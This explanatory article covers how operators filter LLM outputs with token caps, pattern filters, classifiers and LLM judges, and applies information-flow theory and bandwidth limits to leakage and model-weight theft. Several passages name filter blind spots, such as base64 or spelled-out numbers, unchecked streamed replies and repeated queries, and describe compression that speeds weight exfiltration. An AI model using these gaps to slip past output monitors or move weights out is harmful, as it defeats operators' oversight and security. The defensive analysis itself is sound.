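# Counting tokens or reading meaning: how AI model outputs are monitored

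## Three ways to filter a model's output: counting, matching and reading

Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants, usually check a model's text before delivering it. An output filter is one such check, which lets the text through, blocks it, or flags it for a person to look at. Operators use filters against instructions for making weapons, customers' card numbers, stolen passwords, and wholesale copying of the model itself.

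Filters also differ in what they measure. A volume-based filter acts on the amount of output, in bytes, requests or tokens, regardless of its content. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word.) A pattern filter looks for listed words, strings or formats, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card. A semantic filter assesses what a text means, usually with a trained model. That model may be a classifier, trained to sort text into categories such as allowed and harmful, or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output.

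### The path of one reply

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chat assistant why a payment failed, and the model's reply of about 150 tokens includes another customer's card number.

The first count happens before the model writes anything. Cloudflare, a company that relays internet traffic, estimates the number of tokens in each prompt on its way to a model. Cloudflare's *Token counting* gives an example rule that blocks any prompt above 4,000 tokens, and another that limits each internet address to ten prompts a minute of more than 2,000 tokens. The count is approximate because models split text into tokens in different ways, and when the software cannot find the prompt inside a request, it counts the whole request. The customer's question passes because it is only a dozen tokens long, and since the count covers only input, the rule does not limit the length of the answer.

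Cloudflare offers the rule mainly to protect computing resources, and a prompt's token count closely reflects how much of them it uses. The count is a weaker sign of an attack. For that purpose, Cloudflare suggests blocking a prompt of more than 3,000 tokens only if its content also looks like prompt injection, an attempt to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* describes the prompt injection score, which runs from 1 to 99, with lower values meaning higher risk.

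The model now writes its reply one token at a time. The software that runs it counts the tokens and ends the reply if the count reaches the operator's maximum, called the token cap. Operators can also limit tokens over time. WSO2's *Token based rate limit*, a documentation page for software that manages traffic to models, describes how to set a maximum number of reply tokens per minute, hour or day. The bank's 150 tokens are far below any plausible limit of either kind.

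The reply then leaves the data centre as about 600 bytes, normally encrypted. A limit on outbound data applies at this point. It covers the total bytes sent across many users and many hours, so one reply makes no visible difference. Its main use is to slow the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Many companies route the traffic through a gateway, a relay between the model and its users, which inspects the text itself. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* documents a pattern filter that scans both prompts and replies for sensitive data. This is the first filter on the path with a good chance of stopping the card number. If the operator has chosen "block", the gateway discards the reply and sends an error message. If the operator has chosen "flag", the customer receives the reply and the gateway logs the finding. The filter scans only the raw text and does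 not decode base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters and digits, so it would miss a card number in that form. It would also miss one spelled out in words if the pattern describes digits.

A classifier can sit at the same gateway. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its service runs Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts and replies to check for thirteen categories of hazard, including violent crimes, privacy, indiscriminate weapons and elections. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* explains that the model labels each text safe or unsafe and lists the categories that an unsafe text violates. Such a model can flag a dangerous instruction even when no list anticipates its wording. It may also recognise a card number as private, but it cannot establish whose card it is without access to the bank's records. The check typically adds about half a second. The service splits long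 replies into chunks and classifies each one separately, so it can miss a meaning that emerges only when two distant passages are read together.

The LLM judge follows instructions that the operator writes in ordinary language. In MLflow, a software platform for building applications on such models, these instructions can refer to the original request and the reply, and the check runs after the model has finished and before the caller receives anything. The bank could ask whether the reply discloses information about anyone other than the person who wrote the question. This is the rule the bank cares about, and neither a digit pattern nor a general "privacy" category expresses it. The check requires another run of a language model for every reply.

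Reading also adds delay because the filter may have to wait for the rest of the reply. Chat products usually stream a reply, showing each piece as the model produces it. A running tally can cut off a stream at any token, but a scan for card numbers needs all sixteen digits, and a judgement of meaning may need the last sentence. Cloudflare therefore holds back a streamed reply until it is complete, then runs its pattern filter. Its classifier works the same way on one of the classifier's two interfaces. On the other, Cloudflare says the classifier evaluates a streamed reply and logs the result, but the user gets the text regardless. MLflow does not run its check on streamed replies at all. An operator can therefore have a semantic filter switched on and still send out text that has not been checked before the user sees it.

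### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Bytes and tokens measure length, which is only a rough guide to the amount of information. The mathematician Claude Shannon defined an exact measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word he credited to J. W. Tukey. Learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds, as with a fair coin toss, gives one bit. Three tosses have eight possible results and give three bits. A roll of a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

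Possibilities are often not equally likely. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits, and it takes the probabilities p of the outcomes into account:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since an observer mostly expects the usual result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Loading a fair die so that it shows six half the time and each other face one time in ten lowers its entropy from 2.58 bits to 2.16.

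Entropy also sets the minimum average length of a record of the outcomes. Shannon gave the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two binary digits are enough to record each letter, but writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes only 1.75 digits per letter on average. This equals the entropy of the source, so no code can have a lower average.

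Ordinary prose is far more predictable than dice rolls. Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write. A token count therefore gives only an upper limit on the information in a reply, and the true amount can be much lower. If a model chooses each token from 131,072 possibilities (2 to the power 17), a token carries at most 17 bits and a reply of 150 tokens carries at most 2,550, though a reply made up of stock courtesies carries far less.

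None of this yet relates the output to anything else. Mutual information does: it is the number of bits that seeing one thing tells, on average, about another. To calculate it, take the entropy of the quantity X and subtract the entropy that remains once Y is known:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Someone rolls a fair die out of sight and tells a friend only whether the number is even. This leaves three possible faces instead of six, so the friend's uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, and the friend has learned one bit about the die. If the person had instead reported the result of a separate coin toss, the message would have been just as long, but the friend would have learned nothing about the die.

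Shannon reached the same formula by studying noisy telegraph lines. If a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred, it transmits information at 919 bits a second. This is less than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so heavy that the digits received have no connection with those sent, half of them will still match by chance. Subtracting the errors would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do equally well by flipping a coin.

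If X is a protected fact, such as a password, and Y is the model's output, their mutual information is one measure of leakage, which is how much an observer learns about the fact from the output. Computing it requires specifying the fact and knowing how the output varies with it. Counting bytes requires neither, but it still gives an upper bound on leakage, because an output cannot reveal more bits about a password than it contains in total.

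### Leaving meaning out, and trying to put it back

Shannon deliberately excluded meaning. Messages often refer to things in the world, he wrote, but these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The designer of a telephone line does not know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for every message they might choose, and its design depends on the set of possible messages and their probabilities. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) accordingly places the technical problem of how accurately symbols arrive on a different level from the semantic problem of how well the receiver's interpretation matches what the sender meant. Unlike a telephone line, a filter against harmful output is used to make a decision about one particular message.

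The philosophers Bar-Hillel and Carnap soon tried to measure meaning, which Shannon had set aside. *Semantic Information* (Bar-Hillel and Carnap, 1953) presents a theory described at greater length in a technical report from the year before, *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952). The theory starts from the idea that a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it rules out. Their example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be any of four kinds, so there are 64 possible states. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" is true in four of them and rules out the other 60.

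The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes two scores for a sentence, a content score of 1 − p and an information score of log₂(1/p), where p is the sentence's probability before anyone knows the facts. If all 64 states are equally likely, the sentence about a and b has a probability of 1/16, so its content score is 0.94 and its information score is 4 bits. "a is female" rules out half the states, so it has an information score of 1 bit.

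A contradiction rules out every state, so it receives the highest possible content score and an infinite number of bits. These two results have troubled readers ever since. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted them and called such a sentence "too informative to be true." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Luciano Floridi replied that only true statements should count as information, and he scored them by how closely they fit the actual situation. This solves the problem with contradictions, but it excludes false statements, such as defamatory claims, which a filter often has to stop.

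The other awkward result is that mathematical truths score zero. "17 × 19 = 323", for example, is true in every possible state and so rules out nothing. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had in mind an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics, and they granted that the amount of information might be rather high for some real people. RSA, a common method of encryption, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A sentence that names the two primes lets its reader decrypt the messages, yet it scores zero. The score depends only on how much a sentence excludes, not on its subject or possible uses. Today's semantic filters instead rely on training examples or written instructions, so they make mistakes that an operator can discover only by testing.

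### What an alarm is worth

Two rates describe those mistakes. The true-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, for instance because a sixteen-digit order number looks like a payment card number. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be for an output to be flagged. Lowering that threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more harmless ones.

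When harmful outputs are rare, most of the outputs a filter flags can be harmless, even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose that 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, so ten million outputs include 100 harmful ones. A filter that catches all 100 but has a false-positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 10,000 harmless outputs, so only about 1% of the flagged outputs are harmful. If the filter caught only half the harmful outputs, that share would fall to about 0.5%.

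The filter with no misses would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% to bring the ratio down to one false alarm for each real one. Confirming such a rate takes a large test. A filter with a rate of 0.1% raises one false alarm on average among 1,000 harmless samples, and often none, so a test of that size with no false alarms is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. An easier remedy is to send whatever the first filter flags to a second, more careful one. If the second filter clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps every real one, the reviewers are left with about 100 of each. This works only to the extent that the two filters make different mistakes.

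The arithmetic applies to counters as well as classifiers. A cap of 4,000 tokens has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for any given harm, and both depend on how the lengths of harmful and harmless replies compare. The bank's leak is shorter than many innocent answers, so no cap would separate it from them. Stealing a very large file requires sending a lot of data, so a limit on volume can help prevent it. Counting is fast, takes little compute, and works on encrypted traffic that no classifier could read. How far an operator can rely on it depends on how well the amount of output indicates the harm in question.

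## Why equal numbers of bits can do unequal harm

The upper limit that a token count sets on information has a general formula. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vⁿ different replies of n tokens. Entropy is highest when every possibility is equally likely, and its maximum is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, as lecture slides from École Polytechnique set out. A reply of n tokens can therefore carry at most this many bits:

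n × log₂(V)

A 100-token reply from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most about 1,660 bits. This limit holds whatever the reply means and whatever code the model uses, because no code can increase the number of possible replies.

Such a ceiling protects anything much larger than itself, so limits on volume suit model weights. Most secrets are far smaller. A sixteen-digit card number holds at most 53 bits and an encryption key often holds 128, so an ideal code could fit the card number into four tokens and the key into eight. A ceiling low enough to protect them would leave no room for a useful answer. An operator who allows replies of ordinary length therefore has to judge how dangerous a leak below the ceiling would be, and the number of bits is a poor guide to the danger.

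### Two programs and a 64-bit secret

In 2009, the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith used two short programs to show that equal numbers of bits can do unequal harm. *Quantifying Information Flow Using Min-Entropy* (Smith, 2011) applies them to a 64-bit secret, a whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, with every value equally likely. The all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The nine-bit program always prints the last nine binary digits of the secret. An observer knows how both programs work and sees what they print.

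Mutual information is symmetric, so we can calculate each program's average leakage starting from its output. The secret determines what each program prints, so the leakage equals the entropy of the output.

Seven secrets in eight make the all-or-nothing program print 1. Each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 produces an output of its own, with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. The entropy is

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + 2⁶¹ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 64 ≈ 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 bits

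The nine-bit program has 2⁹, or 512, equally likely outputs, so by this measure it leaks exactly 9 bits, slightly more than the all-or-nothing program.

The two programs leave very different chances of guessing the secret in one try. The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret one time in eight. The rest of the time, 7 × 2⁶¹ values remain possible and a guess is almost hopeless. These cases add only 2⁻⁶⁴ to the overall chance of success, which is just above 1/8. The nine-bit program leaves 55 binary digits unknown, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, about one chance in 36 quadrillion. A correct guess is about 4.5 quadrillion times as likely after the all-or-nothing program, even though that program leaks fewer bits.

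A larger secret widens the gap. Smith's original version, reproduced in Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), uses a secret of 8k bits. The all-or-nothing program leaks about k + 0.17 bits, and its counterpart, which prints the last k + 1 digits, leaks k + 1. For an 800-bit secret, the first program leaks about 100.2 bits and leaves a 1/8 chance of a correct guess, while the second leaks 101 bits and leaves a chance of 2⁻⁶⁹⁹.

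The number of bits is an average, and it can look much the same whether a program discloses everything occasionally or a little every time. Almost all of the 8.17 bits, for example, come from multiplying 64 bits by one eighth. Averaging suits Shannon's theory, which deals with many uses of a line, over which luck evens out. But *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that someone trying to learn a secret may see only one output, or a few. Smith gives a more extreme case, a noisy line that passes on a 64-bit secret correctly about one time in 1,024 and otherwise delivers a random number. Its mutual information is at most about 0.05 bits, yet an observer who takes each output to be the secret will be right about one time in 1,024, compared with one in 2⁶⁴ for a blind guess.

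The remaining uncertainty also doesn't give a useful guarantee. Fano's inequality uses it to set a minimum probability that a single guess will fail. For the 64-bit secret, this minimum is about 86% with the all-or-nothing program and 84% with the nine-bit program. The true figures are 87.5% and practically 100%. Because the bound is nearly exact for the all-or-nothing program, mathematicians cannot tighten it much in general, even though it is far too low for the nine-bit program.

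The average number of guesses an observer would need can be just as misleading. *Measuring Information Leakage using Generalized Gain Functions* (Brennan, 2016) describes a secret with one value of probability 1/2 and a huge number of others, each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An observer who tries the most likely value first is right half the time, even though the secret's entropy is 500.5 bits and Smith puts the average number of guesses at about 2⁹⁹⁷.

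### Scoring the chance of a correct guess

Smith's alternative starts from the threat itself. He defined the vulnerability of a secret as the probability that an observer who picks the likeliest value guesses it correctly in one try. An output can change which value is likeliest. To find the vulnerability afterwards, one works out the chance of a correct guess for each possible output, then averages these chances according to how often each output occurs. Min-entropy leakage compares the two:

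leakage = log₂(vulnerability after / vulnerability before)

A leak of x bits multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 2ˣ. The chance starts at 2⁻⁶⁴ for both programs. The all-or-nothing program raises it to just over 2⁻³, a leak of 61 bits, and the nine-bit program raises it to 2⁻⁵⁵, a leak of 9 bits. The figures 61 and 9 match the difference in danger much better than 8.17 and 9 do.

Min-entropy is the logarithm of 1 divided by the vulnerability, and it never exceeds Shannon entropy. So if only one bit of Shannon uncertainty about a secret remains, an observer can guess the secret at least half the time. Low remaining Shannon entropy is therefore a reliable sign of danger, but a secret can still be easy to guess when the remaining entropy is high.

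When all secrets are equally likely and the secret fully determines the output, min-entropy leakage equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The all-or-nothing program has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs and the nine-bit program has 512. This partly supports counting, as long as one counts the outputs a program could print rather than the length of the one it did print. A limit of three decimal digits would not affect the nine-bit program, but would stop nearly every disclosure by the all-or-nothing program, whose outputs can be twenty digits long. A chat model's reply depends on many things besides any one secret, so the same count gives only an upper limit on the leak.

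Min-entropy assumes that the observer always makes the best guess, but it still averages over outputs. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) presents it as a way to study the worst case instead of the average, which is true only of the guess. Someone who sees the all-or-nothing program print a twenty-digit number knows the secret for certain. The score of 61 bits combines that case with the seven in eight that reveal almost nothing, whereas a filter has to decide about a single output.

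Zhu, Srivatsa and Hajek argued in *Quantitative Information Flow Metrics* that Smith's measure is also misleading. They compared a checker that reports whether a password equals a given value with a program that reports whether the password lies in the upper half of its range. Each has two possible outputs and doubles the chance of a correct guess, so each leaks 1 bit of min-entropy. Shannon's measure gives almost 0 bits for the checker and 1 bit for the other program, which better reflects the danger over repeated use. Sixty-four well-chosen higher-or-lower answers can identify a 64-bit password, whereas a checker may reject trillions of guesses before it accepts one. Zhu and colleagues showed how to build infinitely many pairs of programs that two such measures rank in opposite orders.

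Smith described a medical test for which his measure, min-entropy leakage, is zero. In his example, 0.8% of patients have a certain cancer, and the test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 7% of healthy patients. A positive result raises the probability of cancer to about 9.4%. The best single guess is still "no cancer", as it was before the test, so the leakage is zero. But an insurer who saw the result would have learned something valuable.

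Min-entropy leakage also doesn't account for the effort needed to work out a secret. Suppose the secret is a 100-digit prime number and a program prints its product with a random 101-digit prime. Only one 100-digit prime divides the product, so the measure counts the secret as fully revealed, although finding it takes a great deal of computation. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory has the opposite flaw, since it gives a score of zero to a sentence that names the two factors.

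### Scoring what an observer can do

Guessing a whole secret in one try is only one of the things an observer might want. In 2012 Smith and three colleagues extended his measure to cover others. Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, describe the result, g-leakage. It requires a gain function g(w, x), which states how much an observer gains, on a scale from 0 to 1, by making guess w when the secret is x. The observer's prospects before any output are

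V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

The value before an output is seen is the average gain from the best available guess, taken over all possible secrets. The value afterward is found by calculating the same quantity for each output and averaging the results. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the second value to the first. If only an exact guess counts, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can reward guessing a location close to the right one, the first few digits of a number, the sex of an unnamed person, or a correct password within three tries.

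Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a database that holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users. A program picks one user at random and prints that user's name and password, and three observers read the output. The first wants the entire database, and for that observer the program leaks 10 bits out of 10,000. The second wants one particular user's password, and the chance of guessing it rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 506, a leak of 1.016 bits out of 10. The third wants any user's password, and the chance of guessing one rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, a leak of 10 bits out of 10.

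Gain functions can also distinguish programs with nearly equal min-entropy leakage. An all-but-three program prints every bit of a 64-bit secret except the last three. A single guess at the secret then succeeds one time in eight, so the program leaks 61 bits, practically the same as the all-or-nothing program.

If the observer gets eight guesses, the all-but-three program becomes more dangerous than the all-or-nothing program. Only eight values fit its output, so the observer can try them all and is certain to find the secret. Eight guesses barely help after the all-or-nothing program, because the observer either already knows the secret or faces an enormous number of possibilities.

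Now suppose that a wrong guess sets off an alarm, so a correct guess is worth 1, no guess 1/2, and a wrong guess 0. Before seeing any output, the observer does best not to guess. The same is true after the all-but-three program runs, because any guess has only one chance in eight of being right, so the leakage is zero. The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, and the observer can then guess safely. This raises the average gain from 1/2 to (1/8 × 1) + (7/8 × 1/2) = 9/16, a leak of 0.17 bits, which reverses the earlier ranking of the two programs.

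Leakage of a 64-bit secret, in bits:

| Program | Mutual information | One guess (min-entropy leakage) | Eight guesses | One guess, with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8.17 | 61 | 58 | 0.17 |
| Nine-bit | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| All-but-three | 61 | 61 | 61 | 0 |

A thief who has copied an encrypted file would prefer the all-but-three program because he can keep trying keys, but someone at a cash machine that keeps the card after one wrong code would prefer the all-or-nothing program.

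Whatever the gain function, seeing the output of a program with N possible outputs cannot multiply anyone's expected gain by more than N. Someone who can't see the output could pick one of the N possibilities at random and act as if it were real. They would be right one time in N, and so would achieve at least 1/N of the expected gain of someone who sees the output. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove a more general version, the "miracle" theorem, which states that leakage under any gain function is at most the min-capacity. Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage that a program can have under any starting beliefs. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) for this reason describes it as the most robust estimate of leakage. The ceiling of n × log₂(V) bits therefore holds for g-leakage too.

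Engineers have used the same idea against attacks that measure how long a computer takes to reply. Smith recalls one from 2003 that recovered a 1,024-bit encryption key over a local network in two hours. A defence he analysed with a colleague disguises each message before decryption and makes decryption take one of a few fixed lengths of time. The number of bits leaked then grows only logarithmically with the number of replies the attacker times.

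The limit restricts only how much an observer's chance of guessing a fact can rise, whatever that chance was at first. Ten bits can turn a chance of 1 in 1,024 into certainty, but they can raise a chance of 1 in 2⁶⁴ to only 1 in 2⁵⁴. Such guarantees are therefore weakest for facts that people could almost guess already.

One program is safer than another for every observer, whatever the observer knows or wants, when anyone could compute the safer program's output from the other's. For example, a person's state of birth determines the country of birth, so a program that prints only the country can never leak more than one that prints the state. Similarly, an operator who shortens or blurs a reply by a fixed rule gives no reader extra information about the secret. The converse also holds, though it was hard to prove. If one program never leaks more than a second under any gain function and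 any starting beliefs, then processing the second's output is enough to reproduce the first's. Two unrelated replies usually have no such order, so comparing them requires an assumption about the reader.

Some later measures avoid choosing a gain function by taking the worst case. *An Operational Approach* (2018) defines maximal leakage as the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) places maximal leakage in a wider family of measures that again use gain functions. The drawback for an output filter is that the worst case includes disclosures that would harm nobody.

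### A score for forbidden answers

With a language model, the thing to protect may be the answer to a harmful question, and the user may already have some idea of it. A person can also gather harmful knowledge from answers that are each harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore score a whole set of exchanges by how far it raises the user's belief in the forbidden answer. They call the score impermissible information leakage:

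leakage = p_after × log₂(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the user assigns to the forbidden answer before and after the exchanges. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can use another language model in place of the user and measure the probability it assigns to each option.

The logarithm alone gives a ninefold rise in belief the same score, about 3.17 bits, whether the rise is from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009. But the first rise leaves a user fairly sure of the harmful answer, while after the second the user still thinks it very unlikely. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief accounts for this difference, so the first rise scores about 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03.

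Scoring belief in the right answer also avoids a weakness of measures based on uncertainty. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argued that such measures fail when an observer's assumptions may be wrong. Someone convinced of a wrong answer who begins to doubt it becomes more uncertain but moves closer to the truth. Impermissible information leakage is positive in that case if belief in the forbidden answer has risen.

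The score still depends heavily on the user. For example, a reply might be 81 times as likely if the forbidden answer is correct as it is otherwise. A user who starts with a belief of 0.1 and updates by the rules of probability will reach 0.9, which gives the 2.85 bits above. A user who starts at 0.001 reaches only 0.075, for a score of about 0.47. A user who was already 90% sure becomes almost certain, but the score is just 0.15 because the model added little. If that small increase in confidence is what makes the user act, the score understates the harm.

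### What a guarantee costs

Glukhov and colleagues base a safety guarantee on the average of this score over the replies a model might give. When a question has several forbidden answers, the calculation adds their scores. Unlike mutual information, it leaves out permitted answers. If a reply makes a would-be attacker confident of a harmless answer, mutual information can be high even though the operator has no reason to object.

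A filter satisfies the guarantee for a given harmful question if the average leakage over k exchanges is at most ε, whatever the user asks and whichever of a specified set of starting beliefs the user holds. Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues also give a bound for a filter that treats each exchange separately. If each exchange leaks at most ε on average, k exchanges leak at most k × ε plus a term for the connections between the answers. Under certain independence conditions, that term is zero.

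They describe a simple filter that meets the bound. It delivers the model's answer with probability t and otherwise sends an empty reply, which is assumed to reveal nothing. The operator sets t by dividing ε by the largest average leakage that any single question could cause. If that leakage is 2.85 bits and the operator will tolerate 0.1, the filter delivers about 3.5% of answers. Spreading the same 0.1 bits over ten independent exchanges reduces this to about 0.35%. If harmless users get no value from an empty reply, the model is on average only 3.5% or 0.35% as useful to them as it was without the filter.

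Because ε limits an average, this filter resembles the all-or-nothing program. Most attempts produce nothing, but each has a 3.5% chance of producing the complete answer. Someone who asked the same question a hundred times would have about a 97% chance of getting the complete answer at least once. The operator must therefore enforce the limit of k exchanges, which is difficult if one person can open several accounts.

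A cleverer filter might waste fewer replies, but it could not avoid the conflict entirely. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for every filter that meets the bound, measuring usefulness by how much a reply tells a harmless user about a question of their own. It cannot exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the permitted leakage, ε
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain even for someone who knew the answer to the harmful question
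- the information that the reply gives about permitted answers to the harmful question

The limit applies for each harmful question and each assumed attacker, so the smallest sum is the effective limit. For a person asking how to bake bread, the uncertainty term is large, because knowing how to make a poison doesn't help answer a question about baking. A doctor who asks what dose of a drug is lethal wants the same fact as a poisoner, so the uncertainty term is close to zero, and any usefulness much above ε has to come from information about permitted answers. Under the theorem, a filter can therefore reduce usefulness slightly for most users and severely for a few. Forbidding more questions can lower the limit but never raise it.

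Experiments with current models show a similar conflict, though they cannot show that it is unavoidable. In *SNEAK* (2026), a model writes a message that should identify a secret to an ally without letting another reader infer it. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the other reader. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4 Scout, came close to maximum usefulness but leaked heavily, and none consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage.

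The guarantee covers only the starting beliefs that the operator has assumed, so these have to include the beliefs of people with middling knowledge as well as those of experts. Impermissible information leakage measures how much a reply raises a user's belief, and the belief of a user who is already 90% sure can't rise much. An operator who planned only for experts would therefore underestimate what the same reply does for a competent amateur. This is true even though *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) proves that an observer who acts on mistaken beliefs cannot expect to gain more than one whose beliefs are accurate.

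The operator must also specify which answers are forbidden. For a multiple-choice question, this means marking one option. For a request to write malware, Glukhov and colleagues define the forbidden set as every text that contains a working implementation. Nobody can list all of these texts, and no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it belongs in the set. In practice, a trained classifier or a human reviewer has to judge which answers are forbidden before anyone can calculate the leakage, so their mistakes carry over into the calculation.

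## Bandwidth limits that protect model weights

A limit on outbound data slows the theft of model weights whatever form the stolen data take, so an operator can protect the weights without deciding which answers to forbid.

A leading model's weights can fill a terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes. A thief needs most of them, because each token the model writes depends on weights throughout the file, and a model with half its weights would work less than half as well. Replies are so much smaller that a terabyte would hold about 1.7 billion replies as long as the bank assistant's.

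Suppose a company keeps a 1 TB model in a data centre whose only outgoing line carries 10 megabytes (MB) a second. An attacker who controls every machine inside and uses the whole line needs 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send the weights out. If the company cuts the rate to 0.1 MB a second, the theft takes about 116 days. The slower line can still carry about 14 million replies a day, each as long as one of the bank assistant's.

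The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the permitted rate. No encoding gets around this limit, just as none gets around the ceiling of n × log₂(V) bits on a reply, but a thief can compress the file first. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimate that attackers could compress weights up to 16 times with little loss. ("Exfiltration" means smuggling data out.) That would cut the 116 days to about a week.

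### How much a model writes in its lifetime

The company cannot set the limit below what its customers need, so the method depends on how a model's total output compares with the size of its weights. Ryan Greenblatt estimated this ratio in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024).

Greenblatt's argument starts from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling. Under this rule, a developer who wants the most capable model for a given training budget should train it on about 20 tokens per parameter (weight). Greenblatt reasoned that a company would not run its best model on vastly more tokens than it used in training, because it would do better to spend the money training a better one. He therefore expected lifetime use to be at most 10 or 100 times the number of training tokens, and perhaps well below that number. Much of that use consists of prompts, which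 never have to leave the data centre, so the number of tokens generated might be close to the number of parameters. This is the favourable end of his range, and he allowed that total output could be a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights.

Greenblatt also estimated the output of a future model, which he called GPT-6 and assumed to have 100 TB of weights. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, that is 3,200 TB, or 32 times the size of the weights. At 1 bit a token, the books would take up as much space as the weights. He supposed that compression could bring each token down to 0.1 bits, which would reduce the total to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

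The estimate applies only to a company's most powerful model. Developers often train cheaper models to answer far more questions, and these can generate many more tokens than they have parameters. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees.

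### Compressing replies so that the limit can be lower

Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model, and the outer one deals with customers. Both also hold a weaker model whose loss the company could tolerate. As the inner centre encodes a reply, the weaker model predicts each token, and a token with predicted probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a predicted probability of 99% takes only about 0.014 bits. The outer centre runs the same weaker model to recover the text. This technique, called arithmetic coding, extends the principle of Shannon's four-letter code.

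In a test that Fabien Roger ran for Greenblatt's post, a small model trained to imitate a larger one compressed the larger one's answers to less than 1 bit per token. Greenblatt considers 0.1 bits per token unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to write in ways the smaller one can predict. Both were early research models, and the larger one always output its most likely token, which makes text easier to compress.

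In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested compression on real chatbot conversations. According to the accompanying blog post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and adding small sets of extra weights trained on particular subjects reduced it to 9%. If Greenblatt's eight billion books compressed equally well, they would take up about 290 TB, almost three times the size of the weights.

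These methods restore every word, but a chat user mostly wants a useful answer, whatever its exact wording. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible. After arithmetic coding, the rewritten answers to mathematics and coding problems took up about 3% of the original size.

Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. A large model answers them, and the small model revises its work. The inner data centre can run its own copy of the small model to work out what the questions will be, so only the large model's answers, ten bits in total, have to leave. On problems that the small model had failed and a larger one had solved, the method corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers, depending on the test.

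Much of the gain came from letting the small model think again. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23% of the answers with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a harder mathematics competition, it did better answering its own questions (11%) than with the large model's help (7%).

The limit still counts bits, but shortening replies in this way means the company must again judge meaning, because it has to know whether the short version gives the customer the right answer. It can check the result of a mathematics problem, but it would need a reader to judge legal advice.

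### Time to notice a theft

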